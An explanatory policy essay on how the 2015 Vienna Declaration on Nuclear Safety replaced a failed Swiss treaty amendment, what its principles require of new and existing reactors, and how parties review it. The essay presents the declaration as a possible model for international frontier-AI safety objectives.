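# The 2015 Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety as a model for international safety objectives for frontier AI

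## How a proposed treaty amendment became a declaration

In the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety of 9 February 2015, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety agreed that new nuclear power plants should prevent accidents and, if one happens anyway, avoid radioactive releases that come too soon for people nearby to be protected or that are large enough to need long-term protective measures. The declaration is a political commitment with no legal force, adopted in place of a treaty amendment that could not win consensus. It may be a useful example for people who want governments to agree on safety objectives for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because states agreed on which outcomes a dangerous technology has to avoid even though they could not agree on new law.

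### The Convention

The Convention is a 1994 treaty on the safety of land-based civil nuclear power plants, in force since October 1996. States negotiated it in the years after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. By early 2015 it had 77 Contracting Parties (the states and regional organisations it binds), including every country with operating nuclear power plants except Iran. ENSI's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025), a notice from the Swiss nuclear safety inspectorate, puts the number of states at 98 a decade later.

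The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets general duties. Each party must give a regulator the money and authority to do its job and keep it separate from any body that promotes nuclear power. Each party must also license plants, assess their safety throughout their lives and test emergency plans. Article 18, on design and construction, calls for "defense in depth", meaning several reliable layers of protection against a release of radioactive material. The Convention doesn't specify a number for how unlikely a meltdown must be, and for radiation doses it refers only to each party's national limits.

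The lack of detail was deliberate. The drafters called the treaty an "incentive Convention", a phrase the State Department explained to American legislators in papers printed as the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995). Countries could join early and apply basic principles while still building up their own regulators, and self-improvement and periodic review would bring everyone to a higher level of safety over time. The State Department was thinking particularly of governments running older Soviet-designed reactors, which were riskier than newer ones. Strict technical limits would presumably have kept some of those governments out.

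The only pressure on a party comes from the other parties' questions. At least every three years, each party submits a national report on how it carries out its duties, and the others examine it at a review meeting, where the debates are confidential. A party that falls short faces only criticism from its peers. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, the treaty prescribes only that they consult each other.

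### What Fukushima changed

Japan had gone through this process several times. At the 2008 review meeting, other parties criticised it for being slow to overhaul a reporting system that had produced falsified inspection data, and urged it to check how well its reactors would withstand earthquakes, according to documents that Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* draws on. Japan nonetheless asserted in its 2010 national report that it "has ensured implementation" of the Convention. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, quotes that line in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015) and judges that Japan was failing to uphold the treaty's provisions on independent regulation and safe siting.

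In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. More than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, and radioactivity contaminated water, food and air. The Japan Times (2015) reported that thousands of people who had lost their homes were still in temporary housing almost four years later. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* gives a higher figure for Chernobyl, which displaced over 300,000 people. But Fukushima happened in a rich country with a long-established nuclear industry, so it was harder to blame on Soviet design.

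Regulators focused on the harm to land. At an extraordinary meeting in 2012, the Convention's parties observed that the displacement of people and contamination of land called for every national regulator to find ways to prevent severe accidents with effects beyond the plant site, and to limit those effects. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) said more bluntly that nobody could tolerate another accident that left entire areas uninhabitable for long periods.

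### The Swiss proposal

The first attempts to toughen the regime were more ambitious than the Swiss amendment. Hibbs recounts that right after the accident, Russia and Switzerland both proposed making the IAEA's voluntary safety standards and expert reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected the idea as an intrusion on their sovereignty. By 2014, Russia had moved to the opposing side.

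In December 2013 Switzerland tried a smaller step and proposed adding one paragraph to Article 18. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the eventual conference reproduces the wording. The paragraph would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim at preventing accidents and, if one occurred, at "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". Its second requirement was that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

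Few governments objected to the first demand in principle, and almost all of the dispute was over the second. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, so an objective that covered only new construction would have left most of the existing risk unchanged. But Article 6 of the Convention already obliged each party to make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to the plants it had when it joined, meaning every improvement unless its cost or difficulty was out of proportion to the benefit. If a plant could not be brought up to standard, the party was to plan to shut it down, though it could consider its energy supply and economy in choosing when. The Swiss paragraph applied the same objective to old plants as to new ones, and did not repeat the "reasonably practicable" test.

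The sentence could mean comparing an old plant with the objective, seeing where it falls short and doing what is appropriate, or it could mean a duty to rebuild the plant. ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* acknowledges that some countries complained of this ambiguity, and the complaint seems fair. An earlier Swiss idea, to bar construction of any "Generation II" reactor, the broad family to which most of the existing fleet belongs, had already met a similar objection. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*, it did not survive early discussions because the term was too vague.

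### Article 32 and the risk of two regimes

Article 32 sets out how the Convention can be amended. A review meeting can adopt a proposed amendment by consensus. If there is no consensus, two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with abstentions counted as votes, can send the amendment to a diplomatic conference, which must be held within a year. The conference must make every effort to reach consensus, but if it cannot, a two-thirds majority of all Contracting Parties may adopt the amendment. With 77 parties, that meant about 52 votes, regardless of how many attended. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties, about 58, have ratified it, and it binds only those that have done so.

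A majority could change the treaty's text but could not bind a state that refused to ratify, and this limit shaped the whole negotiation. The likely supporters were countries with no nuclear plants and countries such as Switzerland, France and most of the rest of the European Union, where national law already contained similar requirements. The amendment would have required little change from them. The states that would have had to change most were the most likely to stay outside. ENSI names the United States, China and India as major nuclear countries without whose consent many reactors would have escaped the stricter rule. The parties would then have kept reviewing one another under two different sets of obligations.

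An amendment could also take years to enter into force. The parties to another nuclear treaty, on the physical protection of nuclear material, had adopted one through the ordinary procedure in 2005, and Hibbs pointed out in February 2015 that it was still not in force.

### The arguments

Switzerland won a vote for its conference at the sixth review meeting, held from 24 March to 4 April 2014. It had consulted engineers, regulators and diplomats from more than 50 countries beforehand. Bloomberg reported that American officials nevertheless felt ambushed by the vote. The Swiss account, ENSI's *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014), states that all the parties accepted that the proposal captured one of the main lessons of Fukushima, and that the resistance was to amending the treaty.

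The European case for amending the treaty rested first on its record. The Convention's system of reports and questions had let Japan certify its own compliance a year before the meltdowns, and the effects of such an accident cross borders. Hans Wanner, ENSI's director general, also argued that reactor technology keeps developing and that states routinely amend treaties in response to new developments. The Council of the European Union's draft *Council Decision issuing directives to the Commission for the negotiation of amendments* (2014) similarly argued that the Convention, unamended since 1996, needed to catch up with the latest safety standards.

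Europeans could also say that they were asking others to do only what they were doing themselves. In July 2014 the European Union adopted a directive, 2014/87/Euratom, with much the same objectives for its own members. The French utility EDF was spending about €10 billion on extra safety features such as bunkered back-up power and emergency cooling. American utilities expected to spend about $3 billion on roughly 100 reactors, largely on portable generators and reserve cooling. The comparison shows that upgrading old plants was feasible, at least in Europe's more heavily regulated electricity markets, but also how much the objectors might have had to spend.

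The United States said it objected to the method. In October 2014, Dahl's Reuters report *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* quoted a senior State Department official who compared the amendment to dropping "a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen" and said that anyone who wanted a new car should buy one. The argument behind the comparison was that the amendment would take years to enter into force, some parties might never ratify it, and the dispute would meanwhile draw attention away from actual safety problems. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reported that other diplomats worried about states already reluctant to submit fully to peer review, which a more demanding treaty might have put off altogether.

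The chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Allison Macfarlane, told two senators in a letter of 30 December (NRC, 2014) that press reports were wrong to say cost was the real reason for US opposition to the amendment. Her denial is hard to accept completely. American experts conceded to Hibbs that many older units might have to close if the Convention forced major reconstruction on them. Bloomberg's *EU Said to Bow to U.S. Pressure to Limit Nuclear Safety Upgrades* noted that US rules excuse plants from buying new safety equipment that the regulator considers too expensive. Cheap natural gas was also putting financial pressure on the industry at the time. Still, the ratification argument holds whatever the motive of the people who made it, because an amendment that the United States, the world's largest nuclear operator, declined to ratify would not have made any American reactor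 safer.

Russia was more open about its concern over cost. Its envoy, Yury Ermakov, seemed amenable to much of the proposal but objected to expensive upgrades of old plants while the ruble was falling, according to an International Business Times summary of a Bloomberg story. Canada also signalled opposition. One European diplomat told Dahl that for some objectors the issue was simply "a matter of national sovereignty". The positions of China and India are less clear. Diplomats told Bloomberg in October 2014 that both had given the European initiative some support, since they were mostly building new reactors and would have had less to refit, but ENSI later listed them among the states whose consent was missing.

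Commercial rivalry was also a factor. Reactor makers meet the same safety target in different ways. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 to hold molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR has a "core catcher" outside it. Hibbs reports that vendors pressed their governments to make sure no new treaty language would make their own design non-compliant or give a competitor's an advantage.

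### From working group to declaration

The parties set up an informal working group to prepare for the conference, led by Rafael Mariano Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna. It met eight times between July 2014 and early February 2015 and heard presentations from fourteen states and the European Commission. Its members thought the conference should proceed by consensus. Under Article 32, the parties are to make every effort to reach consensus, but can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote if that fails. Giving up the vote meant that, in practice, any determined objector could block the amendment.

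By late January the Europeans were backing away from the amendment, and diplomats had begun drafting a text that would need no ratification and impose no new obligations. One American critic, Henry Sokolski of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, told Bloomberg that the European Union "simply blinked". The Americans, who opposed the amendment, were also negotiating from technical redlines. A letter of thanks inside the US regulator, Mamish (2015), credits one of its project managers with helping to write these for State Department diplomats.

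The conference lasted one day, 9 February 2015, at the IAEA's headquarters. The official attendance list includes 71 of the 77 parties, counting Euratom, the European atomic energy community, though World Nuclear News reported about 72. Ukraine, where Chernobyl stands, is not on the list. Grossi told the delegates that consensus on the Swiss text was not possible and that a "split, two tiered, two speed, two system regime" would be a clear loss. He proposed the declaration instead, and they adopted it by consensus.

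Each camp could claim some success. Grigory Berdennikov, who led the Russian delegation, was pleased above all that the Convention had kept its integrity and its parties had not split (Berdennikov, 2015). The US envoy, Eliot Kang, called the result a "political commitment to reinvigorate the principles of the convention itself". Wanner called it a success for Switzerland and said that forcing a vote would have been counterproductive. He had some grounds for calling it a success, because the declaration's principles are in places more specific than the Swiss paragraph, notably on early and large releases, and the parties could start reporting on them at once instead of waiting for 58 ratifications.

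France's nuclear regulator, however, regarded the outcome as a setback because the declaration "does not strengthen the legal obligations of the signatory states". Germany's environment ministry welcomed the declaration. It wrote in *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted* that many countries could now refit their plants along the lines of the declaration, but acknowledged that each state would decide whether to do so.

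## What the declaration asks of new and existing plants

The parties adopted the three principles in the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015) "to guide them, as appropriate" in carrying out the Convention. A party can therefore decide that part of a principle does not suit its circumstances, and nothing in the wording lets the others overrule it. The Swiss proposal set out what plants "shall" achieve, using the usual treaty word for a legal duty, but the declaration uses "are to".

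### Principle 1: new plants

Principle 1 covers the design, siting and construction of new plants. The first objective of all three is to prevent accidents, both while operators are commissioning a plant and once it is running. If an accident happens, the objective is to mitigate possible radioactive releases "causing long-term off site contamination" and to avoid early releases and any release "large enough to require long-term protective measures and actions".

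Under the principle, whether a release is acceptable depends on what it would force people outside the plant to do. The principle does not specify an amount of radioactivity or a probability. A release is early if radioactivity would reach a town before the authorities could evacuate it, and large if families would have to stay away for years or farmers would have to leave their fields unused.

An objective of this kind works for any reactor design, so the AP1000 and the EPR can both comply, although they deal with molten fuel differently. The objective also describes the harm that people remember from Fukushima, which a limit in becquerels (the unit of radioactivity) would not. The drawback is that it depends on how each government responds to a release. A government that allows people back onto more contaminated land needs fewer long-term measures, so the same release might count as large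 in one country but not in another.

Under the Swiss paragraph, plants would have had to avoid any release that caused long-term contamination. Under the declaration, they only have to mitigate such releases, unless the releases are also early or large. Suppose an accident left measurable caesium in the soil for decades, but too little for anyone to have to move away or stop farming. That would have breached the Swiss objective, but it is compatible with the declaration.

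In other respects the declaration is stricter, because it covers siting, commissioning and the timing of releases, which the Swiss paragraph did not mention. Radioactive iodine decays by half in about eight days, so an early release could harm a town that had no time to evacuate and still leave little long-term contamination. The Swiss text covered that case only through a general aim of mitigating an accident's effects, whereas under the declaration new plants have to avoid such releases.

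The parties did not define "new", which is not much more precise than "Generation II", a term the negotiators had rejected as too vague. A plant might count as new if its operator had no construction licence in February 2015, or had not poured concrete, or had not started the reactor. It is also unclear whether a plant is new if construction starts in 2030 but the regulator approved its design in 2008. *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the IAEA's design requirements as revised in 2016, groups plants under construction with operating ones, as plants that may be unable to meet every requirement. It also acknowledges that changing an approved design might not be feasible. A government could cite both points to exempt a half-built reactor from Principle 1.

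### Principle 2: existing plants

Principle 2 calls for "comprehensive and systematic" safety assessments of existing plants throughout their lifetimes. These assessments are meant to identify improvements "oriented to meet the above objective". Improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable" are to be made "in a timely manner". The parties set no interval between assessments, no deadline for improvements and no method for comparing costs with benefits.

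The declaration sets a single objective for old and new plants, as Switzerland wanted, but an old plant only has to move towards it as far as is reasonably practicable. The parties therefore no longer had to fear a duty to rebuild old plants. Article 6 of the Convention already contained that test, so for existing plants the declaration mostly clarifies what safety improvements should aim for. The declaration's full phrase is "reasonably practicable or achievable", and it is not obvious what "or achievable" adds. A strict regulator could take it to cover improvements that are feasible but expensive, while a lenient one could treat it as a synonym for "practicable".

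Routine reviews do not always take full account of improvements in safety standards, or of the cumulative effects of ageing and modifications, according to the IAEA's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*. The regular assessment, or periodic review, compares the plant with current standards, so it can reveal serious gaps even in a reactor that still meets every condition of its original licence.

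The declaration leaves open to interpretation how far the operator then has to go. The German federal and state governments' page *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* describes the commitment as bringing existing plants into line with the standards for new ones "as far as possible". That is more demanding than the agreed text, because many improvements are possible that no regulator would consider proportionate. Joint Project (2023), a network of European non-governmental organisations, is closer to the declaration in a paper on extending reactors' lifetimes. It wants regulators to use WENRA's objectives for new reactors as a reference for identifying reasonably practicable improvements to old ones.

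### Principle 3: national rules

Under Principle 3, which has no counterpart in the Swiss paragraph, national rules are to "take into account" the relevant IAEA safety standards and, "as appropriate", good practices that the parties identify at review meetings. The standards bind states only in operations that the IAEA assists. IAEA staff and consultants draft the standards, and committees of experts review the drafts. Any IAEA member state can nominate experts to the committees and comment on drafts.

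Because the IAEA revises the standards, the declaration can become more demanding without another diplomatic conference. Principle 3 is weaker for old plants, though, because the preface to the IAEA's standards calls their application to facilities built under earlier rules "a decision for individual States". A government can therefore follow the principle and still decide for itself whether its old plants must meet the current standards.

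The parties also asked the IAEA's Director General to send the declaration to the Commission on Safety Standards, which oversees this work, so that it and its four committees could consider adding the technical elements to the standards "as appropriate". Some were already there. The most important, "practical elimination", appeared in a 2004 IAEA guide on reactor containments. In his opening speech, which is attached to the IAEA's report on the conference, Grossi said the agency's board would approve key safety documents within weeks. The IAEA published the revised design requirements in 2016 and a detailed guide, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, in January 2024. The negotiators were at least partly borrowing from work that engineers already had under way, so the declaration doesn't deserve credit for all of this.

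### How the objective becomes engineering

The IAEA design requirements start from defence in depth, which has five levels. Each exists because the one before it might fail.

- **Level 1** prevents faults through careful siting, conservative design and good-quality construction.
- **Level 2** detects departures from normal operation and corrects them before they become accidents.
- **Level 3** consists of safety systems, such as emergency cooling, that protect the reactor core in the accidents its designers have assumed.
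- **Level 4** deals with severe accidents, including a melting core. Its main task is to keep the containment, the strong building around the reactor, intact.
- **Level 5** is the emergency response, on and off the site.

Five levels give much less protection if one event can defeat several of them. A flood that disables both the normal and the emergency power supply leaves the plant unable to cool the core and possibly unable to protect the containment. The IAEA guide therefore recommends separate and different equipment, such as an additional power source that does not depend on the emergency generators, wherever a shared failure could lead to a meltdown.

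Early and large releases are those that level 5 might not be able to handle. The guide defines an early release as one for which off-site protective actions are necessary but "unlikely to be fully effective in due time". A large release is one for which protective actions limited in time and area are not enough. This definition of a large release is slightly broader than the declaration's wording, which refers only to long-term measures. A release that forced a whole region to evacuate for two weeks might be large under the IAEA definition but not under the declaration's.

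No emergency plan or containment would be good enough for some accidents, such as a burst reactor vessel, a hydrogen explosion that breaks the containment, or a core melt during a shutdown while the containment's equipment hatch is open. The design has to "practically eliminate" any such chain of events that could lead to an early or large release. Designers can do this by showing that the chain is physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely.

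Under the guide, engineers first list the ways the containment could fail or be bypassed, and separately trace each possible accident forwards to see whether it ends in one of those failures. They group the results into a manageable number of cases, choose safety features for each case and test whether the features would work. The operator's safety analysis report must then include the whole argument.

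If a spent fuel pool outside the containment lost its water, the fuel would be damaged and nothing could prevent a large release. Designers therefore have to keep the fuel under water. They build the pool to withstand earthquakes and other hazards, arrange the pipes so they cannot siphon water out, and provide several independent means of cooling. They also install reliable gauges and a way to replace lost water, and keep heavy transport casks from passing over the fuel.

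This argument mostly relies on events being very unlikely. Showing that an event is physically impossible is stronger, and preferable under the guide, but engineers can rarely do so. The impossibility has to follow from the laws of nature, and cannot depend on a pump starting or an operator pressing the right button.

The word "practically" also leaves room for disagreement about how unlikely an event must be. In 2015, IAEA staff listed practical elimination among the terms that still needed clarification. The guide published in 2024 has an annex of examples, but notes that they may differ between countries.

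### Putting numbers on the objective

Engineers use two frequencies to estimate how close a plant comes to the objective. Core damage frequency is how often, on average, they expect an accident to seriously damage the fuel in the core. Large release frequency is how often they expect an accident to release a large amount of radioactive material. Both are usually given per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year.

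To calculate core damage frequency, analysts start with events such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power. They estimate how often each event happens, multiply by the probability that the safety systems then fail to protect the core, and add up the results. For large releases, they carry each accident a step further:

Large release frequency = the sum, over all core damage accidents, of (frequency of the accident × probability that it leads to a large release)

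Accidents in the spent fuel pool come on top of this.

The IAEA's design requirements do not set a limit for either frequency or define how much radioactivity counts as a large release. According to the guide, safety goals for new plants, where they exist, typically put core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or once in 100,000 years of operation. If each of the 438 reactors that existed in early 2015 had a frequency of 10⁻⁵, core damage would occur somewhere in the world about once every 230 years on average.

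The guide also describes how national approaches differ. Some states define an early release separately for each site, taking account of how quickly people there could evacuate or take shelter. Others treat a release as large only if it goes far beyond what they accept from a core melt and has a very significant impact on the public or the environment. Still others set both release limits and a target for core damage frequency. Comparing two countries' results without checking their definitions could therefore be misleading.

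Under the guide, meeting a numerical target does not exempt a plant from further analysis or reasonably practicable improvements. Some of the physics of a melting core is poorly understood, and estimates of very rare events depend heavily on the model used. Engineers still have to design the containment to survive core damage, even when they calculate that such damage is extremely unlikely.

### A worked example

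Suppose a regulator sets a target of no more than one large release per million reactor-years (10⁻⁶) and applies it to a new design and to a 1980s reactor with 20 years left to run. These figures are illustrative.

| Plant | Core damage frequency | Probability of a large release after core damage | Large release frequency | Compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New design | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Half |
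| Older reactor today | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times |
| Older reactor with backup power and filtered vent | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times |
| Older reactor with core catcher as well | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 times |

The new design meets the target. The older reactor misses it by a factor of ten, so its periodic assessment includes a search for improvements. Flood-protected backup power would make a meltdown less likely, and a filtered vent would let operators relieve pressure in the containment while the filter traps most of the radioactivity. Together they would cost €50 million and reduce the expected number of large releases by 7 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ over 20 years. If a large release would do €500 billion of damage, the expected benefit over 20 years is €70 million, which exceeds the cost, so the regulator should require both.

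A core catcher, which holds molten fuel that has escaped the reactor vessel, would reduce the frequency by a further 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Over 20 years, that reduction is worth €15 million. But the operator would have to rebuild the structure under a radioactive reactor, which would cost €2 billion. This is more than 130 times the benefit, so the improvement is not reasonably practicable. The older reactor can keep running with a frequency three times the target and still satisfy Principle 2.

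A new design with the same large release frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁶ would fail. New plants are held to a stricter standard, even though neighbours are equally exposed to the risk from old ones, because adding a core catcher during design costs a small fraction of what a refit would. The IAEA guide recommends working on practical elimination from an early stage of design for the same reason. It also acknowledges that some of the equipment for containing a molten core may not fit into an existing plant, and that portable pumps and generators are sometimes the only reasonable improvement. The operator then has to show that staff could connect them in time, and store them where staff could still reach them despite a flood or a blocked road.

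Even here, two careful regulators could disagree. If the damage from a large release were €200 billion, the backup power and vent would be worth only €28 million, a little over half of what they cost. One regulator might drop them, while another might still require them because it holds that a safety improvement should go ahead unless its cost is far greater than its benefit. Both could say they were applying Principle 2.

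### What the loose wording cost

A much more precise declaration probably would not have won consensus. A numerical limit would have required agreement on how to calculate it and on how much contamination people should have to live with, and a definition of "new" would have applied to specific reactors that governments were building. The states that had opposed the Swiss amendment could accept "reasonably practicable" because they had already accepted it in Article 6.

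Countries can agree on the declaration's wording without agreeing on the level of safety it requires. In the IAEA summary report of their April 2026 review meeting, the parties recorded that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles. But a country that requires filtered vents on every old reactor and one that considers them too expensive could both have reported alignment in good faith.

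## How the declaration is followed up without legal force

A party that ignores the declaration breaks no law and faces no penalty. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, points out that the Convention has no verification provisions either, so the gap between the declaration and a treaty is smaller than it sounds. Neither text lets the parties send inspectors to one another's plants.

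Article 5 of the Convention, however, legally requires parties to submit national reports. According to the text published by the IAEA, the parties agreed in 2015 to reflect the declaration's principles in these reports "with immediate effect", mainly under the articles on existing plants, safety assessment, siting, design and operation. Each report should also give an overview of the improvements planned for existing plants. A party that leaves the declaration out of its report breaks a political promise but does not breach the treaty.

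### Whether it changes what the Convention means

Lawyers could still argue that the declaration has an indirect legal effect. Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means or how to apply it. In 2013 the United Nations International Law Commission, an expert body, provisionally described these agreements as "authentic means of interpretation". Such agreements don't have to be binding. In a 2014 case on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice accepted that non-binding resolutions of the whaling treaty's commission may be relevant to interpreting the treaty if the commission adopted them by consensus.

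The declaration seems to fit this description. The parties at the conference adopted it by consensus, presented it as principles for implementing the Convention's objective, and listed the articles it relates to.

The main argument against reading the declaration's words into Article 18 is their history. The parties had just considered adding very similar words to the article and had failed to agree. Reading them in would give Switzerland most of its amendment without ratification. The parties also promised only to let the principles guide them "as appropriate", which would be odd wording for an agreement on what a treaty means. Six of the 77 parties were not on the attendance list, and membership has since grown by 21.

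The argument works better for Article 6, on existing plants. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025) record that this article began as a one-off duty for new members, but that the parties have come to treat it as a continuing duty to reassess old plants and improve them when necessary. Article 31 also gives weight to how parties apply a treaty, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. So one could plausibly read Article 6, together with that practice and Principle 2, as requiring regular reassessment aimed at preventing early and large releases.

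The parties have limited how far this can go. Under the same guidelines, if someone might interpret a suggested reporting topic as extending the Convention's obligations, "the text of the Convention prevails". The question is unlikely to reach an international court anyway, because the treaty's only remedy for a disagreement about its meaning is consultation. The argument is more likely to help one delegation press another at a review meeting.

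### From national report to summary report

In the most recent cycle, national reports were due on 1 September 2025. The IAEA guidelines suggest about 150 pages for a country with operating plants, but each party may choose its own form and length. The other parties had until 15 December to submit written questions, and the reporting party had until 16 March 2026 to answer them.

The meeting opened in Vienna on 13 April. For the first week the parties split into seven groups, each of which included countries with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no plants. Each party presented its report to its group and answered questions from the other members in a closed session. In 2023 the parties had decided against letting people join these sessions by video, partly because of the risk to confidentiality.

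Each group then wrote a review of each of its member countries. A review can credit a country with a "good practice" or a lesser "area of good performance", and can set "challenges" for it to report on next time. In April 2026 the groups identified 22 good practices, 207 areas of good performance, 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, according to the IAEA summary report. They agreed each review by consensus, which apparently included the country under review and so gives that country some power to soften it. The countries also noted that the groups' methods and outcomes had differed, so a country with many challenges may just have had a stricter group.

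In the second week all the parties met to discuss common problems and adopt a public summary report. This report names the countries that missed deadlines, stayed away or asked no questions, but not those whose reactors fall short of the declaration. A government can therefore suffer some public embarrassment for failing to take part, but much less for running an unsafe plant, unless the government or someone else publishes its country's review.

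### The dispute in 2017

The 2017 meeting was the first real test, because the parties had decided in 2015 that it would include a peer review of the technical criteria and standards they used to apply the principles. According to *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (Jammal, 2017), a British adviser, Craig Lavender, led a discussion based on the national reports, the answers to questions and the presentations.

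Some countries gave more detail than others. Most parties stated that their national requirements already reflected the principles, or would if they started a nuclear programme. Most of those with nuclear programmes neither had nor expected any difficulty. A few reported technical problems and a lack of guidance in applying the principles to their existing reactors.

These results are less reassuring than they look. The states that opposed the Swiss amendment had objected mainly to what it might require of old plants, yet two years later most parties with nuclear plants reported no problem with the declaration. They may have made quick progress, but more likely the wording was loose enough that their existing rules already satisfied it. The few that reported difficulties may have taken Principle 2 more seriously than the rest.

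The parties then argued about how much future meetings should discuss the principles, if at all. They held three breakout sessions, and Jammal suggested a small working group to break the deadlock. The parties eventually agreed to reaffirm that the principles "should continue to be reflected" in their actions and reports.

Germany had meanwhile proposed amending two of the Convention's guidance documents to refer to the declaration and align with it. The agreed change was much smaller. In slides for a meeting of regulators that May, Jammal described it as altering the reporting guidelines "to acknowledge the existence" of the declaration. The 2025 edition of the IAEA guidelines still has only one paragraph on the declaration, giving its full title and the date and place of its adoption, and no instruction to report on it.

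The guidelines do include some of the declaration's substance. Under Article 18, parties may describe how they maintain the containment "to avoid long term off-site contamination", a phrase close to the original Swiss wording. Because such reporting is optional, a government can follow the guidelines and either cover most of the declaration or leave it out.

### Participation since then

The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, so the parties did not review one another in person again until March 2023. The table compares the three meetings held since 2015, using the IAEA summary report for 2023.

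| | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting Parties | 80 | 91 | 98 |
| Attended | 77 | 81 | 87 |
| Submitted no national report | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Asked no written questions | 21 | 30 | 33 |

Attendance fell from 96% of the parties in 2017 to 89% at both later meetings. Diplomatic pressure did much to raise turnout in 2017. Jammal wrote to governments and lobbied them. The G7 nuclear safety group's *2017 NSSG Report* (2017) links the number of national reports to its members' coordinated approaches to other governments. Participation seems to depend on someone making that effort before each meeting.

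The decline matters less for safety than it appears to, because none of the thirteen countries that submitted no report in 2026 operates a nuclear power plant. Some other gaps are more worrying. Mexico, which has two reactors, asked no written questions. The IAEA summary report lists Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, as one of three parties that did not respond to the questions they received.

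The parties asked 5,481 written questions in the 2026 cycle, or about 64 for every report submitted. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 (1.4%) unanswered, the same proportion as in 2023. But in 2023 the parties complained that some replies had no technical substance.

Reporting has also become more open. World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017) counted public reports from 78 countries and Euratom that year, up from 36 and Euratom in 2014. The IAEA now posts every report 90 days after the meeting unless the party that wrote it objects, so outsiders can check what most governments claim about their plants. This was much harder before Fukushima.

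The declaration has received less attention over time. In 2017 some parties wanted the technical criteria for improving plants to be a special topic at the next meeting. The special sessions in 2023 were on ageing reactors and safety culture instead, and the one in 2026 was on regulators' capabilities and new technologies. In 2023 the parties recorded that all the countries operating plants, except one they did not name, had reflected the principles in their reports. They added that this country had explained in its presentation how it met the principles. In 2026 they reaffirmed their commitment in a single paragraph and mentioned no exceptions or problems.

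### Whether any plant became safer

All of this is evidence that governments take part in the process, but not that plants are safer. Evidence of safer plants might be a list of reactors that received filtered vents or flood-proof power supplies after 2015, with some reason to think that their owners would not have installed them without the declaration. The national reports contain some of this information, because parties are supposed to describe their upgrades, but the summary reports do not compile it.

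The declaration's own effect is hard to isolate because safety work was already under way when it was adopted. In his opening speech to the 2015 conference, reproduced by the IAEA, Grossi said that nearly all parties operating plants had already completed or committed to safety reassessments after Fukushima, which had led to additional safety measures. Many of the upgrades that governments later reported under the declaration probably came from those earlier decisions. By 2017 the Commission on Safety Standards had also concluded that the IAEA's standards "already reflected" the declaration's technical elements, some of which predated it.

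Germany, for example, would clearly have acted without the declaration. On their page about it, the German federal and state governments welcome the declaration for supporting the development of safety standards "in the direction already taken by Germany". They valued it for its possible effect on other countries.

The United States is a better test, since it had led the opposition to the amendment. It covered the principles in its national report for the 2017 meeting, and other parties questioned it about them. The NRC published the questions and its answers. Because of the declaration, the largest nuclear operator had to explain itself to its peers on a subject it had kept out of the treaty. This was a real change in conduct, but a much smaller step than changing a reactor.

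The process would be most useful if it could stop a government from weakening its rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, set deadlines for licensing decisions and reconsider the model of radiation risk behind its dose limits. Another party could ask in writing whether the revised rules still meet Principle 1, and propose a "challenge" in the American country group. But the United States could reply that the principles guide it only "as appropriate", and as a member of the group it could presumably refuse to accept the challenge. Its critics could get at most an awkward exchange in a closed meeting, and perhaps a published answer.

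### The European Union's binding version

Under Article 8a of the European Union's Directive 2014/87/Euratom, each member state's national rules must require nuclear installations to be designed, sited, built, commissioned, operated and decommissioned with the objective of preventing accidents and, if one happens, avoiding early and large releases of radioactive material. The directive defines an early release as one that would require emergency measures off the site "but with insufficient time to implement them", and a large release as one that would require protective measures that "could not be limited in area or time".

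It also defines what counts as new, which the parties to the declaration did not. The objective applies in full to installations that receive their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For all others, it is a reference for the timely implementation of "reasonably practicable" safety improvements. The cut-off is clear, but it favours some long-delayed projects. Slovakia's Mochovce 3, a Soviet-designed reactor, began supplying electricity in 2023 but counts as existing because its construction began in the 1980s.

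Member states had until 15 August 2017 to write the directive into national law. If one fails, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. Operators must obey the national law, which the national regulator can enforce. The directive also requires a safety review of each plant at least every ten years, whereas the declaration specifies only "periodically and regularly".

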